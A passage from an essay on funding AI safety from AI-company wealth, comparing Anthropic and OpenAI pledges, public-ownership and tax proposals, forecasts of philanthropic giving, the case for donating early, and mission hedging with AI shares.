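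| | Binding? | Amount depends on | Who chooses the use | Who bears the cost | Makes risk more expensive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early investors | Tallinn's future giving: no. Moskovitz's transfer: yes | Their wealth | Tallinn; an undisclosed nonprofit | The investors, partly taxpayers | No |
| Anthropic's founders | No | Their wealth | Each founder | The founders, partly taxpayers | No |
| Anthropic's staff and match | For some staff, by their own account | Shares pledged and hiring date | Each employee | Mostly other shareholders | No |
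| Public Benefit Fund | Shares issued, but no payout required | Size and share price of Anthropic | Anthropic's board | All shareholders | No, though it takes a little from all growth |
| OpenAI Foundation | Must serve its mission, but at its own pace | Its wealth | Its directors | The foundation itself | Not through grants |

Under Anthropic's staff match, other shareholders can bear most of the cost of an employee's donation. Suppose an early employee donates $100 of stock that cost her almost nothing. If she had sold it, she would have kept about $76 after federal tax. The deduction saves her up to $35 more, so the gift costs her about $41 and the government about $59. Anthropic then adds $300 in new shares, which reduces every other shareholder's stake. The employee chooses which charities receive the full $400, of which she has paid about 10%, taxpayers 15% and other shareholders 75%.

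The founders pay for much more of their own giving, because no match applies and the deduction covers only a small part of gifts this large. But they also avoid capital gains tax. If they would otherwise have sold the shares, their $112 billion pledge would cost the government up to $27 billion, so the public would pay for up to nearly a quarter of a gift meant to compensate it.

The OpenAI Foundation is an unusual case because its money is already meant for the public. When it makes a grant, OpenAI's investors lose nothing. The 2025 deal that gave the foundation its shares wasn't a payment for the risks OpenAI creates either. The foundation can block a dangerous release, but that power doesn't depend on its grants.

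The people whom AI puts at risk have no say in how Anthropic's board uses the Public Benefit Fund. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, elects four of the seven directors, and that the founders can elect the other three. Under a pollution tax, the public can at least vote for the government that spends the revenue.

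No arrangement in the table ties the amount given to risk. Tallinn's five-year pledge tied his minimum giving to the price of a cryptocurrency. The amounts in the others depend mainly on the value of an AI company, so the donors give most when the company does well, whether or not it has been careful.

This is also why the giving doesn't discourage dangerous conduct. Suppose Anthropic could add $20 billion to its value either by releasing a model it hadn't finished testing or by finding new customers for an old one. A founder who gives away 80% of his shares loses 80% of his gain in both cases, so the pledge gives him no reason to prefer the safer choice. The same is true of any extra shares for the Public Benefit Fund, which reduce other shareholders' gains equally in both cases.

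The pledges don't reduce the money Anthropic has for building AI either, because pledged shares belong to the donors and matching shares cost the company no cash. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and a private share sale to companies such as Google and Nvidia, for general purposes including computing power. The match could even make AI development a little cheaper, because it gives generous, safety-minded researchers a reason to work at Anthropic for less pay in other forms.

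By these tests, nobody in the table is paying as a polluter would, though some may be giving away money they had no right to keep.

### A safety researcher who gives away half her shares

A researcher who joined Anthropic early to work on keeping its models under human control might have 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the IPO price. If she donates half of them to organisations that test AI models, it isn't obvious whether the donation is a gift or something she owes.

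If only people who cause a risk owe money for it, a safety researcher at Anthropic may owe nothing, since her job is to reduce the risk. Safety research can also help a company build and sell more powerful systems, as Tallinn has complained. But if her work makes Anthropic's models safer on balance, she isn't a polluter just because Anthropic pays her, any more than an engineer who works on a factory's filters is a polluter because the factory pays her.

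If people who profit from a risk owe money too, she is in a weaker position. Her shares are valuable because Anthropic sells powerful AI, not because she makes it safer. If a government institute would have paid her the same salary for the same work, but without shares, she gained the full $8.3 million by choosing Anthropic. Nobody can work out what fraction of the company's value came from taking risks that it shouldn't have taken. If half did, she would owe $4.15 million, which is what she gave. If a tenth did, she would owe $830,000, and most of her donation would be a gift.

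Now suppose she moves to a team that makes the models more capable. She does more to cause the risk than before, so a payment for risk would go up, but her shares, her donation and Anthropic's match stay the same.

It seems wrong to call the safety researcher a polluter. She is better described as someone who received a windfall, has a fairly weak claim to it, and gave half away. If she had given the money to an art museum, it would be harder to say that she had paid anything she might owe, but she would still have been generous.

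An Anthropic employee's donation can't settle what the company owes, just as a factory can't reduce its pollution bill because one of its engineers gives to charity. The company's match comes closer to the polluter paying, because it comes from all the shareholders. But Anthropic would pay nothing if the employee gave nothing, and it would match a gift to an art museum with the same number of shares. A regulator wouldn't let a polluter's employees decide whether the company paid its fine or which charity received it.

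### Public ownership of AI companies

If private giving is a poor way to make AI companies pay, a law might work better. Politicians and companies made several proposals in 2026, and the two best-known would give shares to the public.

On 18 June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, describes a one-time tax that companies would pay in shares to a public fund worth about $7 trillion. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would cover companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales, including firms that run data centres or build advanced robots. They would have to pay within 90 days and split off any business unrelated to AI.

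OpenAI's proposal is much smaller. In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). Under the proposal, other leading AI companies would hand over stakes of the same size. The talks were at an early stage, and it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives the range under discussion as 1% to 5%.

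| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's reported offer |
|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, with penalties for underpayment | Only if the companies or Congress agree |
| Amount depends on | Company value (50%) | Company value (5%) |
| Who chooses the use | The government, within limits in the law | The government, on terms not yet settled |
| Who bears the cost | All shareholders | Probably all shareholders |
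| Makes risk more expensive? | Not through the tax, but the public could vote against risky decisions | No |

Sanders's bill is far more binding than any pledge, and elected officials would control the money. But the amount would still depend on a company's value, so a careful company and a reckless one worth the same would pay the same tax. Because the tax is a one-time payment, neither could reduce it by behaving better afterwards.

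Sanders presents the tax mainly as a way for the public to share in AI wealth, rather than as a charge for risk, because AI companies built their models from "the collective knowledge of humanity". This makes the tax more like an oil royalty than a pollution charge, and the bill's summary names Alaska's oil-funded investment fund as a model. A royalty can be fair, but it isn't meant to pay for damage, and Alaskans would get their yearly payment whether or not there had been an oil spill.

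The planned spending reflects this, as the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, about $350 billion, for direct payments of more than $1,000 per person and for needs such as health care, education and housing. The summary mentions no money reserved for AI safety. If the government spent 1% of the payout on it, AI safety would get about $3.5 billion a year, nearly twice what all the funders in Manifund's breakdown expected to give in 2026.

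The bill would contribute most to safety through the votes that come with the shares. A seven-member commission, including one AI safety expert, would manage the fund and could use its votes to block harmful decisions. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down. With half the stock of every large AI company, the commission might be able to slow all of them, which no single company can do. At Anthropic, though, the founders could use their special share to outvote the commission unless the law changed that arrangement too.

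Public ownership would also give the government the same conflict of interest that AI staff have. If a strict safety law reduced the value of AI companies by 1%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $70 billion. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but it would own half the stock, and a fall in price would reduce the payments that millions of people had come to expect. OpenAI's offer raises this worry more directly. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* interprets it as a signal to Washington that "we want you as a partner, not a regulator".

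Both proposals would take money from charities. At the IPO price, a 50% tax on the Anthropic shares promised to good causes would move roughly $125 billion from those causes to the government. If OpenAI's offer reduced every shareholder's stake equally, it would cost the OpenAI Foundation about $9.5 billion, more than nine times what the foundation said it would spend in a year. Some of what OpenAI offered the public would then come from a charity that already exists to benefit the public.

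Neither plan looked close to becoming law. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, but said the general idea had supporters in the industry. Critics quoted by The Center Square warned that a 50% tax would drive AI companies abroad and put American ones at a disadvantage. The bill has rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax, but they couldn't stop investors from backing new companies in other countries. OpenAI's much smaller offer would probably also need an act of Congress, according to Artvoice.

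A tax on the resources AI companies use would come closer to making polluters pay than a tax on the companies' value. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centres in June, Axios reported. If such a tax rose with the amount of computing, every additional training run would cost more. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026 at about $70.7 billion, and nearly all its long-term commitments are for computing power and infrastructure. A 1% tax on that year's commitments would raise around $700 million from Anthropic alone, more than all the funders in Manifund's breakdown together gave to AI safety in 2025.

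Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, because the same chips can run a harmless translation service or train a model that helps design weapons. A better charge would rise when independent tests found a dangerous ability in a model and fall when the company fixed it. Companies could then save money by making their models safer, as a factory that pays a pollution charge does when it cuts emissions. The charge would work only if evaluators had a legal right to test the models.

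## What AI wealth does to the case for charity-funded safety

No government yet charges AI companies for the danger their models add, so independent safety work still relies on donations, and a growing part of these will come from AI wealth. This changes the situation for other donors. A dentist who gives $10,000 a year to AI safety might wonder whether her money still matters now that Anthropic's staff have pledged billions, and why she should pay for this work at all.

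### How much giving people expect

The best-known forecast covers giving to all causes. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Nan Ransohoff (2026), head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI wealth would soon add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. She added up the OpenAI Foundation's stake, the Anthropic founders' pledge, and Anthropic staff's pledges with the company's match. Together these were worth about $370 billion in May 2026, and her lower figure assumes that donors would want to spend 10% of that each year. Her upper figure assumes that both companies double in value and that donors spend 15%.

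The table compares her total with the estimates for November 2026 in earlier sections, which value OpenAI at its March price.

| Source of money | Ransohoff, May 2026 | At Anthropic's IPO price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220bn | $190bn |
| Anthropic's founders | $90bn | $112bn |
| Anthropic's staff and match | $60bn | $66bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | did not exist | $70bn |
| Total | $370bn | $438bn |

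Two other figures often appear beside Ransohoff's but add little to it. Alexander Berger's estimate of roughly $40 billion a year, from his interview with Smith, uses Ransohoff's own calculation and 10% rate, so it isn't a separate forecast. The Economist's figure of $430 billion, which the wealth magazine Spear's cites, is the total that the two companies' IPOs could make available to charity, not an annual amount.

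The 10% rate is the weakest part of the forecast. Ransohoff defends it by noting that foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. But the OpenAI Foundation holds about 60% of her total, so at that rate it would have to spend $22 billion a year. It has promised to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. If we use that $1 billion and keep her 10% for everyone else, the forecast falls from $37 billion to $16 billion.

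Even $16 billion may be too high. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion with Berger, another speaker pointed out that the wealthy gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year during earlier waves of new fortunes. At that rate, Ransohoff's total would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because giving rates normally describe wealth people are free to keep, while most of Ransohoff's total already belongs to a charity. The same speaker thought her estimate could also be far too low.

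Advisers to rich donors have heard such predictions before. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) describes similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's donations, and predicts that the AI money will be less transformative than people think. Ben Morton Wright, founder of the consultancy Global Philanthropic, told Spear's before Anthropic's IPO that he saw no "hard evidence of billions being committed".

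Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much will go to AI safety. Berger told Smith that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. AI safety would receive $800 million a year if it got 5% of $16 billion, and more than $9 billion a year if it got 25% of $37 billion. The funders in Manifund's breakdown expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, so the new money could be anywhere from less than half of that amount to about five times as much.

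### Why expected money makes later gifts worth less

A problem is neglected if it receives little money for its size. Donors to a neglected field can find excellent projects that nobody has funded. As more money arrives, other donors fund the best projects, so an extra dollar pays for something less useful.

A simple rule is that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. If spending on AI safety rises fivefold, an extra dollar will do a fifth as much good as it does today. A donor who waited three years and earned 7% a year would have $1.23 for every dollar, but she would need $5 to do as much good as giving today.

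A fivefold rise from the 2025 total of roughly $570 million would take spending to $2.85 billion, only $1 billion above what funders expect to give in 2026. By the same rule, a dollar given in 2025 already achieved about three times as much as a dollar given in 2026. A fivefold rise from the 2026 level would require more than $9 billion a year, which is possible only near the top of the range above.

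The rule leaves out that the problem may also grow. If AI becomes twice as dangerous while spending rises fivefold, there is more useful work to do, and the advantage of giving now shrinks from five times to two and a half times. The rule is also just a convenient guess, since nobody has measured how quickly the value of AI safety grants declines.

In December 2025, SecureBio's Jeff Kaufman made the best-known case for giving early. He normally donates half his income, and he was considering giving more from his savings. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other donors that year and $10 million the next, and a donor with $200,000 to give. If she splits her money evenly between the two years, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If she gives it all in the first year, the charity gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. Moving $100,000 to the first year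 raises that year's budget by 9% and lowers the second year's by only 1%. Under the inverse rule, that $100,000 does almost nine times as much good in the first year as in the second.

Kaufman's main reason was that programmes need time to hire and train people, so a charity that grows steadily will probably use $10 million better than one that has to grow tenfold in a year. Early gifts can pay for the managers and systems that the charity will need when larger donations come. He regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

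His advice suits people with cash much better than people with AI shares. Between Anthropic's 2025 buyback and its IPO, its share price rose perhaps fifteenfold while funding for AI safety roughly tripled. An employee who waited could therefore do more than four times as much good as if she had sold and donated in 2025. But she couldn't have known that in advance, and an employee who now waits for a repeat of the past two years is probably making a mistake, because another fifteenfold rise would make Anthropic worth more than $22 trillion.

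### Objections to giving early

One risk is that the new money comes late. When Kaufman wrote, the median forecast on a prediction market was that Anthropic's IPO would happen in June 2027. It happened seven months before that, but because of the lock-up, most of the stock still can't reach charities until 2027. A donor who gave away all her savings in December 2025 has nothing left for charities that run short before then. She could have spread her gifts over two or three years and still given most of the money before the new funding arrives.

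Another objection is that safety organisations can't spend much more money well. A research group with six people may have no good use for an extra $5 million this year. Ransohoff makes a similar point about philanthropy as a whole. She calculates that $50 billion a year would pay for 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that spends about $10 million a year. She thinks there are far too few great organisations to absorb the money.

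Others think she worries too much. The forum post *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* argues that spending another $50 billion shouldn't be hard, since American philanthropy grew by $30 billion in a single year. A July post listed in Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* claims that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, and another proposes new vaccines for diseases that affect the world's poorest people. These replies are more convincing for vaccines than for AI safety, because health programmes can buy more doses, while a safety laboratory has to find researchers who could earn far more at an AI company.

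If safety groups can't absorb much money, that is a reason to give early to organisations that train researchers or start new groups, so that the field can use more money later. Waiting is unlikely to help, because later donors will face the same shortage of people and have much more money to spend.

The pledges might also fail. Suppose spending is equally likely to rise fivefold or stay the same. A dollar given later then does as much good as 20 cents given now in the first case and a full dollar in the second, or 60 cents on average, so giving now still does about 1.7 times as much good. But suppose spending would halve in the second case because donors lose much of their wealth when the boom fails. A later dollar is then worth $2 in that case and $1.10 on average. Waiting becomes slightly better, because the donor might be one of the few with money left.

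The case for giving early therefore depends on whether AI shares could crash while safety work still needed money. The post *AI stocks could crash* describes this as a real danger. Several large donors hold stakes in Anthropic, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, apparently still has investments in Meta. If AI shares crashed, other shares would probably be falling too, and donors could lose half their capital.

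### Whether AI shares pay out when the money is needed

Foundations usually either refuse to own shares in companies they object to or ignore the conflict and invest for the best return. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, the economist Brigitte Roth Tran (2017) suggested that some foundations might instead buy extra shares in those companies, so that their investments can do well when their cause gets worse. She called this strategy mission hedging.

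Her standard example is a foundation that fights lung cancer and owns tobacco shares. If more people smoke, the shares rise and the foundation has more money for its campaigns. If smoking declines, the foundation loses money but needs it less. The shares work like insurance against a setback to the cause.

In her model, a foundation first chooses its investments. An outside event then changes both the amount of harm in the world and the value of those investments, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. If it moves a small part of its money from asset k to asset j, the expected benefit changes in proportion to:

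E[V] × E[rⱼ − rₖ] + Cov(V, rⱼ − rₖ)

Here V is the good that an extra dollar does, and rⱼ and rₖ are the returns on the two assets. The first term reflects the ordinary reason to prefer an investment, which is that it earns more on average. The covariance in the second term is positive if asset j tends to earn more than asset k when a dollar does more good. A mission hedger accepts some of the company or industry risks that an ordinary investor tries to diversify away, because those risks are tied to her cause.

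The strategy works only if money does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives the example of an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit. If there are twice as many smokers, the same campaign helps twice as many people. Conservation can work this way too, because losing the last part of a species' habitat does far more damage than losing the first.

The forum post *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* applies the idea to AI. If AI advances quickly, AI companies become more valuable, and researchers have less time to make the technology safe. Tallinn expected much the same, and he invested in AI companies partly to have more money for safety work when he thought that work would be most urgent.

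Suppose a donor can hold AI shares or cash, and AI is equally likely to advance fast or not. The shares will be worth $180 if it does and $20 if it doesn't, while the cash will be worth $100 either way. The expected good from each choice is the money she would have in each future times the good a dollar would do there, averaged over the two futures.

| | Fast AI | Shares collapse | Score if money is worth 3 times as much under fast AI | Score if money is worth 3 times as much in a collapse |
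|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| AI shares | 180 | 20 | 280 | 120 |

If money is most useful under fast AI, the shares score (3 × 180 + 20) ÷ 2 = 280, 40% more than the 200 for cash. Their score falls to (180 + 3 × 20) ÷ 2 = 120, 40% less than cash, if money is most useful in a collapse. The shares and the cash are both worth 100 on average, so these differences come entirely from the covariance term in Roth Tran's formula. A donor who thinks money is equally likely to be most useful in either case gains nothing on average from holding the shares instead of cash.

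These scores apply to a single donor too small to change how much good an extra dollar does. For the field as a whole, the advantage is much smaller. Under the inverse rule, if all safety funders kept their money in AI shares, the result would be only about as good as 104 in cash, even if money were worth three times as much under fast AI. They would have plenty of money under fast AI but almost none in a collapse. They would do best to keep five-eighths of their money in shares, which would give them 150 under fast AI and 50 in a collapse, about as good as 114 in cash. So the field shouldn't rely completely on AI shares, even if they are a good hedge.

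It is also unclear whether AI shares are a good hedge. The post *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that they are not, because safety groups probably need money most if advanced AI goes badly, and AI shares might crash in that case. For example, an AI system might cause a disaster, after which governments shut down the most profitable models. Safety groups would then have politicians' attention and a great deal to do, but their donors would have lost most of their wealth.

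The post also gives the best counterargument, that AI shares would most likely fall because the technology had disappointed investors. In that case, there would be more time to make AI safe and less need for money. But share prices also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities or dangers. Anthropic's stock fell by about a quarter in the six days after its first close and had more than recovered by 3 December, while safety groups had about the same work to do throughout those two weeks.

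*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, the most detailed test of the idea, found little support for it. Using data up to early 2022, the essay compared a hedge with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money, and the hedge usually did worse. The essay estimated that a simple basket of AI-related shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress, where 1 is a perfect match. An index of semiconductor companies had a correlation of 0.17 with AI systems' performance on standard tests, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies.

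Those results are out of date in an important way, because the leading AI developers were then companies such as Google, whose share price depended mostly on other business. Anthropic sells little except AI, so its shares should follow the technology more closely. But the essay also found a problem that better data wouldn't remove. If transformative AI is far away, a diversified portfolio has many more years to grow. When the essay's model allowed for this, no reasonable set of assumptions favoured the hedge.

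The hedge also works only if owners of AI shares sell them. Anthropic's value multiplied during 2025 and 2026, when AI was advancing very quickly, yet many employees preferred to keep their shares. The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend about 0.5% of its stake in a year. If donors keep waiting for a higher price, safety groups benefit little from the gains but still suffer in a crash.

Mission hedging also does little to justify early investment in AI companies. Roth Tran assumes that a foundation buys shares from other investors and is too small to help the company. A commenter on *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage* warns that venture capital is different, since it can increase the money a company has to spend. Even shares bought from other investors can affect a company if charities own enough of them. Roth Tran cites a model in which ethical investors could change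 a polluting company's behaviour once they made up about 20% of its investors. Shares promised to good causes already amount to a sixth of Anthropic.

A donor with cash or ordinary investments therefore has little reason to buy AI shares for the sake of AI safety, because the field already depends heavily on their value. She can help more by keeping her money elsewhere, giving most of it before the new money comes, and holding some back in case AI shares crash.

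### What AI wealth funds badly

The argument about neglectedness applies to each kind of work separately. If Anthropic's staff give $1 billion to technical research, an extra dollar for technical research does less, but an extra dollar for a group they never fund does as much as before. Other donors therefore matter most for work that AI wealth is unlikely to fund.

With Anthropic's donation match and the tax savings, an early employee can give charities more than five times as much as she could give a political candidate by selling the same shares. For a newer employee with a one-to-one match, the multiple is more than two and a half. To justify giving to the candidate instead, either employee would have to think a dollar to the campaign would do that much more good.

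US law also limits how much each person can give directly to a federal candidate. A billionaire Anthropic founder faces the same limit as any other donor, so a campaign that relies on direct gifts needs many donors. Very rich people and companies can still give unlimited sums to independent political groups, and Anthropic has given to one, Public First Action. Political work won't necessarily lack money, but much of the money may come from companies with a direct interest in the result. A campaign for strict regulation may be more credible if its money comes from elsewhere.

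Groups that want to halt the development of more powerful AI can also expect little money from people who chose to build it. A gift of $10,000 would have covered more than 2% of the yearly budget that Elmore projected for PauseAI US, but a negligible share of a large technical laboratory's budget. The money would therefore matter more to PauseAI US, though this doesn't show that its campaign will work. A lack of other funders isn't a sufficient reason for a donor to support the campaign if they think a halt would be harmful.

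METR and the Tarbell Center refuse money from AI companies' staff, so they need ordinary donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere, even when an Anthropic engineer has $50 million to give. Supporting them also helps them stay independent, because a watchdog that can't pay its researchers may eventually have to relax its rules about whose money it accepts.

Other large funders may fill part of these gaps, though. Suppose Coefficient gives $10 million a year to a technical laboratory and Anthropic's staff take over that funding. Coefficient can then give the $10 million to a watchdog, so AI wealth has in effect funded the watchdog without giving it money directly. This lowers the value of the dentist's gift even to organisations that refuse AI money. The effect is much weaker for groups that Coefficient doesn't want to fund, and a watchdog with one very large donor is still vulnerable if that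 donor changes its mind.

Groups outside the United States may have difficulty too. Anthropic matches gifts only to 501(c)(3) organisations, so a small European policy group needs either an American partner that can receive the money or donors willing to give without the match. Its local supporters may be able to give directly and deduct their gifts at home.

### Whether ordinary donors should leave the bill to the developers

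The dentist might instead stop giving on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI should pay to make their products safe. In *What Will Happen When the A.I. Barons Give Back?*, Wallace-Wells (2026) asked what the great AI fortunes "owe the rest of us". If they owe the cost of safety work, it seems unfair to ask someone who has made no money from AI to cover it.

Her money will do less good if AI shareholders are going to fund the work anyway, for the reasons already given. If they should pay for it but won't, the work needs her money as much as before.

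The stronger case for holding back is that her gift subsidises the companies. OpenAI gave METR free access to its models but did not pay for METR's investigation of its agents. A company in another industry might have had to pay outside experts for such a review, but METR's donors covered most of the cost of this one. If charities routinely do such work for free, AI companies can earn money from risky products while other people pay to check them. Politicians may also feel less pressure to make the companies pay if the work seems to be getting done.

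The size of this subsidy depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If each donated dollar leads AI companies to cut their own safety spending by 40 cents, the donation adds 60 cents of safety work. The dentist's gift would then do less good, but it would be pointless only if the companies cut their spending by the full dollar.

When donors fund safety work, companies are most likely to cut back on the work they need for their own business. For example, they have to test whether a model gives customers dangerous instructions, because an embarrassing failure could cost them sales. A charity that did this testing for free would mostly be saving them money. But a company is unlikely to pay for a campaign to restrict it, or for a researcher who wants to show that its safety plan won't work, so donations for that kind of work are unlikely to replace company spending.

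Ordinary donors also have almost no power to make the companies fund safety work by refusing to give. Anthropic had about $17 billion in revenue in its latest quarter, roughly 30 times what all the funders in Manifund's breakdown gave to AI safety in the whole of 2025. The dentist would have no noticeable effect on the company by keeping her $10,000. If every donor stopped at once, the companies might notice, but they could respond by hiring a few consultants who are friendly to them. Independent researchers would have to find other jobs, and the public would be less safe.

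The case for giving anyway is that people in danger shouldn't have to wait for those responsible to pay. If a factory poisons a village's well, the villagers can buy filters while they argue with the owner. He still owes them the money, and a court might later make him repay it. The dentist is in a similar position because she is among the people AI puts at risk. She is less likely to be repaid, but safety work funded only after the harm is done would come too late to protect her.

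In his interview with Smith, Berger made the related argument that charity has a natural role in AI safety because governments move more slowly and "you don't necessarily want" companies to regulate themselves. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, but he said these have struggled to keep their staff. Donors can pay for expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators can later hire the people who have it. He was sure that Redwood, which contributed to the investigation of OpenAI's agents, would not exist without charitable funding.

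Berger is probably right on this point, though he runs a large grantmaker and can be expected to favor grants. A law that makes AI companies pay for independent tests only works if qualified people are available to carry them out, and training them takes years. If donors had waited for the companies to pay, nobody outside the industry might have been able to investigate in August 2026.

None of this means that the dentist has a duty to fund AI safety. Cordelli's rule that debtors can't choose their causes applies to the people who owe the money, and the dentist isn't one of them. She wrongs nobody if she buys malaria nets instead. An Anthropic founder who makes the same choice may still owe something to the people his company puts at risk.

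If she does give to AI safety, she can fund work that makes the companies more likely to pay in future. A 1% tax on a year of Anthropic's spending commitments would raise around $700 million. If a $10 million campaign increased the chance of such a tax by one percentage point, the expected revenue from Anthropic alone would be $7 million for every year the tax lasted. The campaign might fail completely, and the government might spend the revenue on something other than AI safety. But unlike another grant for product testing, a campaign would give AI companies reason to expect that they will eventually have to pay for the risks they create.
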